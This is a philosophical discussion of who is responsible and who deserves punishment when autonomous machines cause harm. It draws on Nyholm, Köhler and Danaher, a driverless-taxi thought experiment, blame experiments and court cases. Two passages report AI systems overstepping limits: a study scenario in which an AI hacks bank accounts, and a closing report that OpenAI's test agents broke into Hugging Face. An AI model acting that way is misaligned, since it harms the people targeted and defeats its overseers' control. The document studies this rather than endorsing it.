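Sebastian Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, accepts that current machines have supervised agency and that Nyholm identifies the right people to hold responsible in the bank robbery and the two car cases. He even grants that a machine can have intentions, if an intention is just a state that plays the right part in producing behaviour. But he denies that a machine and its supervisor act together.

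Philosophers generally agree that two people who go for a walk together have a shared intention, unlike two strangers who happen to be walking side by side. They disagree about what a shared intention involves. Köhler tests Nyholm's claim against three accounts of it.

On Margaret Gilbert's account, people who share an intention take on commitments to one another. If we are walking together, I owe it to you not to wander off, and you are entitled to complain if I do. Köhler argues that only agents who can be morally responsible can have such obligations, so a car cannot share an intention. This account may rule out too much, since it apparently means that a small child cannot rake leaves together with a parent either.

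John Searle holds that each person must have an intention of the form "we intend to go for a walk", and that such intentions are a basic biological phenomenon. Cars are not biological, so they cannot have them. Köhler adds that even without the biological requirement, Searle's account gives no clear way to tell whether a machine has such an intention.

Michael Bratman's account is the most favourable to Nyholm, because it could in principle apply to simpler agents. Suppose Anna and Ben are going to paint a house. They share an intention to do so if:

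1. Anna intends that they paint the house, and so does Ben.
2. Each intends that they do it because of both their intentions, and through plans that fit together.
3. All of this is common knowledge between them.

A passenger and a car do not need to meet even the first condition. The passenger may intend to use the car to get home, while the car intends only to drive to a certain address. The car can do its job without either of them intending that *they* go home together. The other two conditions then fail too, because they depend on the first.

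Nyholm has said elsewhere that he has in mind collaboration within a hierarchy, which might seem to require less of the collaborators. Köhler answers with Scott Shapiro's extension of Bratman's account, in which one person has authority and the other adjusts their plans to fit that person's orders. This changes how their plans come to fit together, but the two must still share an intention. Köhler thinks that most machines won't need to share an intention, and that those in Nyholm's examples don't, though he doesn't rule out that some machine could.

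### Using a machine as an instrument

Köhler proposes instead that people are responsible for machines because they use them as instruments. An instrument can be an agent, as police dogs are. The people who train and sell such dogs must make sure that the dogs are fit for the work, that handlers can control them and that buyers know the risks. The police must not set them on innocent people and must take care that bystanders don't get hurt. Similar duties apply to the designers and users of AI, and Köhler thinks they should be stricter, because people have more control over a machine than over a dog.

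He doesn't think it matters morally whether the instrument is an agent. If a bystander has a five per cent chance of getting hurt, it makes no difference whether the risk comes from a dog or from a machine that works at random.

This also gives Köhler an answer to the problem of unpredictability. Nobody can predict the moves of a strong chess program, but those moves can't hurt anyone. Someone who sends an armed robot into battle without being able to predict what it will do is reckless, and is responsible if it kills the wrong people. The designers of a self-driving car, by contrast, test it until they are reasonably confident that it is reliable, though they can never rule out a crash. If it then hurts someone, they or its users may still be responsible, depending on how large the risk was and how bad the harm was. If the risk was low enough and everyone took due care, Köhler says the harm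 was an accident and nobody is responsible.

Most of Nyholm's conclusion holds even if we don't call the relationship "collaboration". We blame the adult for the bank robbery because the adult planned it, could have stopped it and was able to understand that it was wrong. None of this depends on whether the child shared the adult's intention, and Köhler suggests that the adult was just using the child as an instrument. He also points out that Nyholm's five questions are the ones we would ask if any instrument had hurt someone.

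But Nyholm's confidence that there will be a responsible human is harder to maintain. On Köhler's account, starting and supervising a machine gives people duties, and whether they are responsible for a particular injury depends largely on whether they met those duties. There will therefore be some injuries for which nobody is responsible. Köhler, like Tigard, denies that this is a responsibility gap, but his answer leaves Danaher's retribution gap open for the same reason as Tigard's.

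### Nyholm's later work

Nyholm returned to these questions in *Humans and Robots* (March 2020), published five months before Köhler's paper. Sand (2020), in a review titled *Sven Nyholm*, reports that the book again compares machines to children and classifies human–robot collaborations by how the humans and robots interact. Sand also reports that Nyholm treats whether robots are agents as partly a normative question, tied to how we should allocate responsibility. If so, it is harder to settle who is responsible by first working out what kind of agent a machine is, as Nyholm's earlier paper tried to do.

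Nyholm and Jilles Smids's argument about whether a robot can be a good colleague may be the closest thing to an answer to Köhler. According to The Ethics Blog (2020), they argue that many of our demands on colleagues concern how they behave at work more than how they think or feel. By a similar standard, a car might count as working with its passenger even if they shared no intention. But this looser kind of collaboration would not explain why the passenger is responsible for what the car does, since people are not generally responsible for what their colleagues do.

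Danaher and Nyholm also wrote a 2021 paper together about "achievement gaps", which arise when automation leaves workers with less to take credit for. Nyholm (2025), in *The Future of Human Responsibility*, argues that people's motives differ for praise and blame, as do the standards for deserving them.

In medicine, Nyholm now accepts that there are gaps even though doctors and hospitals choose to use the machines. In 2023 Nyholm, Lang and another colleague argued that "black box" medical AI, whose reasoning people cannot follow, creates responsibility gaps that would cause serious moral problems if ignored. They propose that the people involved voluntarily take on some responsibility, even for things that are not strictly their fault. A doctor who did this could apologise to a patient's family and help to put things right, but would not deserve punishment as a result.

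## Does a responsible human also deserve the punishment people want?

Danaher accepts that one person can deserve punishment for what another agent does, as when a gang leader orders a killing. On his view, the person must have enough control or influence over the agent's choices, and must also have intended the harm or been reckless or grossly negligent about it. Nyholm's account helps identify the people who direct a machine, but it is little help in judging how much they are at fault, since someone can run a machine with great care and still be in charge of it when it kills.

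### A driverless taxi

Suppose a driverless taxi kills a pedestrian who is carrying a large mirror across a road at night. The software classified the reflection as empty road. A passenger had ordered the ride. A remote supervisor was watching ten taxis and could stop any of them. One company operates the taxis, and another supplies and updates the driving software.

The answers to Nyholm's five questions are mixed. The remote supervisor oversaw the taxi. The passenger started the trip, and either the passenger or the supervisor could in principle have stopped it. The taxi drove in the operating company's preferred style. The passenger was closest to the road, but the supervisor's job was to watch it. The supplier understood the software best, though the operating company knew broadly how it worked. Nyholm doesn't say how to weigh these answers, but most of them point to the operating company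 or its employee, so on his account most of the responsibility probably lies with them.

Now suppose everyone took due care. The two companies had tested the taxi for years, nobody had reported a problem with mirrors, and the supervisor had only half a second to react. On Danaher's test, nobody is culpable, not even the operating company, which knew that its taxis would occasionally hurt someone but had kept that risk low. Köhler would call the death an accident. The answers to Nyholm's questions don't change, though, because none of the questions is about how careful people were.

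Suppose instead that the supplier's engineers had warned the operating company's managers that the taxis were failing to detect people carrying mirrors and panes of glass. The managers kept the taxis running because a pause would have delayed their launch in another city. They were reckless, because they knew about a serious risk and took it for a poor reason. Danaher and Nyholm can agree that these managers are responsible, and on Danaher's standard they also deserve punishment. The supervisor does not deserve punishment, because nobody had told her about the problem.

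The two accounts conflict when everyone was careful. If Nyholm means only that the operating company must explain what happened, fix the software and help the family, Danaher has no reason to object. But Nyholm's objection to the insurance scheme means he needs a human whom it would be right to punish, and nobody in this case fits that description.

Many real cases will fall between the two versions. For example, the operating company might have skipped a test that a careful competitor would have run, without knowing that anything was wrong. *In the loop, out of sync*, an anonymous 2026 conference abstract, reports that Köhler and two colleagues think familiar standards of negligence and recklessness cover most supposed responsibility gaps. They may be right about responsibility, but finding someone who was merely negligent does not close the retribution gap under Danaher's standard for punishment,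 which he states but does not defend.

### When the questions lead to different people

In a 2020 reply to Nyholm, R. de Jong agreed that automated cars do not act independently of humans, but argued that responsibility gaps and retribution gaps are still a real worry. One person may be able to stop a car, another may be able to update it, and a third may have the best view of what it is doing. Nyholm had described a car that serves both its owner and its manufacturer, but de Jong pointed out that the owner and manufacturer have different goals and are not working with each other. This makes it hard to hold them jointly responsible in the way we could hold two adults who planned a robbery together.

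The taxi case is easier in this respect, because the supervisor works for the operating company and the supplier has a contract with it. It would be harder if the supplier had built its software from packages written by several groups that had never heard of the taxi company.

De Jong also considers giving everyone involved a share of the blame, but worries that the shares may not add up to the amount the harm calls for. Blame probably doesn't work like this. If three adults rob a bank together, each can deserve a full sentence rather than a third of one. What each person deserves depends on what they did and how culpable they were. A retributivist can therefore accept that the total blame is small even though someone has died. The pedestrian's family may find this much harder to accept, which is the mismatch that concerns Danaher.

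### Nobody is responsible, or nobody knows who is

De Jong's other difficulty is working out who did what when many people were involved. But someone may still be responsible even if we cannot tell who. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) argues that the usual concept of a responsibility gap is defective and proposes replacing it with two others. An epistemic responsibility gap exists when it is hard to identify who is to blame. A control misalignment exists when the wrong people have control, or the right people have too little. An example of control misalignment would presumably be a remote supervisor who has to stop the taxi but whose video arrives two seconds late.

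Suppose somebody switched off one of the taxi's safety checks a week before the crash. The operating company and the supplier blame each other, and the records are missing. Somebody may well deserve punishment and be escaping it, so a retributivist has the same complaint as when a murderer is never caught. A witness, or an inquiry with the power to demand documents, might reveal who did it. If everyone had instead taken due care, complete records would only confirm that nobody deserved punishment.

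Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that there are responsibility gaps. They argue that some harms are blameless, and that the blame for others falls indirectly on people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. Including regulators is useful because Nyholm's questions would not lead to an official who licensed the taxi without checking it properly. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp think we should worry instead about whether people build machines with a morally acceptable level of risk.

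A grieving family may be unable to tell a death that was nobody's fault from one with a hidden culprit, since nobody goes to prison in either case. They also have some reason to be suspicious, because a company at fault would benefit from keeping poor records. Good records could therefore help even when nobody was culpable, by giving the family a reason to believe that nobody was.

### Would punishing the human in charge satisfy people?

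Even if Nyholm finds the right human, punishing that person might not give people what they want. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, surveyed 3,315 US residents about offences in medicine and war. The offender was an AI program, a robot or a human, and was either supervised or completely autonomous. On a four-point scale starting at zero, the wish to punish averaged 1.42 for machines and 2.41 for humans. Respondents wanted to punish the machines even though they mostly doubted that this would achieve retribution or deterrence.

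The participants also thought that people and companies connected with the machine, such as its supervisor and manufacturer, deserved punishment. They blamed a supervisor more when the machine was supervised than when it was autonomous, which fits Nyholm's emphasis on supervision. But Lima and colleagues asked only whether punishing the machine would achieve retribution, not whether punishing its supervisor would.

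Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested a version of Sparrow's story on 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. A general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but its pilot bombs surrendering soldiers instead. The pilot was human in half the versions and an AI in the other half. In all three countries, people held the general more responsible when the pilot was an AI, though less responsible than they held a human pilot. They also assigned a good deal of responsibility to the AI, so the total responsibility assigned to the general and pilot was about the same whether the pilot was human or an AI.

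Kneer and Christen regard this as evidence for the retribution gap. It suggests that people look for somebody to hold responsible when a machine does harm. But the participants rated moral responsibility, not how much punishment anyone deserved. Someone who agreed with Nyholm could give the general a high rating without wanting him in prison.

Nyholm also gives a lot of weight to who sets a machine's goals, but people's judgements fit this part of his account less well. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told about 160 people that an AI system had hacked bank accounts after a user asked it to make money. When the hacking was the AI's idea, participants rated the AI's blame at 74 out of 100 and the user's at 50. When the user had told it to hack the accounts, they rated the AI's blame at 47 and the user's at 87. People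 would probably give little blame to a taxi passenger who only chooses a destination.

Owners may be treated more harshly. In one of three experiments in *The Double Standard of Ownership*, Washington and Friedman (2025) told some of their 179 participants about a robot that attacked an elderly neighbour with dementia who had entered its owner's backyard. They set the story in a gated yard so that the owner would seem less negligent. These participants still blamed the owner more than the robot, by about one point on a seven-point scale. Perhaps they thought it was careless to keep a robot that might attack someone. If not, they blamed an owner who was not clearly at fault, which is what Danaher fears.

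A supervisor may also get blame that belongs elsewhere. *In the loop, out of sync* describes two experiments, with 780 participants in all, about a patient who died after a hospital AI wrongly gave them low priority. In the first, people held a nurse about equally responsible whether she had to approve each of the AI's decisions or could only step in, and much less responsible when she had no such role. In the second, people blamed the hospital's IT staff and board more when the system was badly designed, but did not blame the nurse any less. The public might likewise keep blaming the taxi's remote supervisor after learning that her managers had ignored warnings.

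These judgements were all about stories, but Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, let 149 people in a German laboratory reward or punish one another with real money. Participants solved puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would decide another person's payment. Some could delegate to another participant, others to an algorithm that performed equally well. The affected person could add up to €4 to the decision-maker's pay or deduct up to €4 from it.

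People gave an average reward of about €1.30 to someone who had delegated to an algorithm that failed, and €0.85 to someone whose own answers had failed. Delegating to a human made no significant difference. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can escape punishment more easily by delegating to machines. The evidence is modest because the average response to failure was still a reward, the difference was only about 45 cents, and nobody had lost more than a small payment. But if companies can expect the same leniency after a serious accident, the humans Nyholm holds responsible may attract less anger than his argument requires.

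None of these experiments shows whether punishing the human would leave people satisfied. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, review research on the wish to punish AI and warn of a "satisfaction gap" between what the law does and what the public expects. They discuss a proposal by Abbott and Sarch to appoint a "responsible person" who would be liable for an AI system's crimes. They counter with Mulligan's argument that victims cannot simply choose to get satisfaction from punishing someone other than the apparent cause of their suffering.

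Danaher also suspects that people who blame the makers will remain unsatisfied. But his example of the 2008 financial crisis, when people wanted individual bankers punished as well as banks, suggests that a human culprit can matter more to people than the entity that did the harm. Researchers could test this by telling people that a supervisor had gone to prison and asking whether they still wanted somebody punished. They would need to vary whether the supervisor was at fault, since people may be satisfied when a reckless person is punished but not when a scapegoat is.

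### What courts have done

After the Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, an Arizona prosecutor decided there was no basis for charging the company. A grand jury charged the test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Both accounts can explain why Vasquez was a proper target. She was supervising the car and could have braked, but the NTSB found that her phone had distracted her. Arizona defines endangerment as recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury, so her plea also meets Danaher's standard, though for endangering Herzberg rather than killing her.

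But Nyholm's questions also lead to Uber, because it decided how the car drove and was better placed to understand it. The NTSB criticised the company's poor oversight of its test drivers. This does not prove any manager was reckless, and no criminal trial examined the question. M. C. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having little control over it. The term fits Vasquez only in part, since she could have watched the road.

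In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami, hearing *Benavides v. Tesla*, assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla blamed the driver and said it would appeal.

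Unlike ordinary compensation, punitive damages are meant to punish, and Florida law generally allows them only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence. The jury therefore applied a test close to Danaher's and found that Tesla met it, even though jurors thought McGee was more at fault. Tesla owed only a third of the compensation, but the punitive damages were for its own conduct and were not reduced to reflect McGee's share of the blame. Still, a company will pay any damages that survive an appeal, which may not satisfy people who want to see an individual punished.

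These cases support Nyholm's claim that courts can find responsible humans behind automated cars. They are a weaker test of Danaher's prediction, which concerns more autonomous machines. Both cases involved a distracted person at the wheel who was supposed to be watching the road, and a driverless taxi has no such person.

Nyholm's account also depends on people being able to supervise a machine and stop it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI that November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. If the allegation is true, OpenAI cannot escape responsibility just by showing that it lost control of the agents, because better safeguards might have prevented that. But a risk can be foreseeable without anyone having foreseen it, so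 proving the allegation would not by itself show that anyone at OpenAI was reckless.
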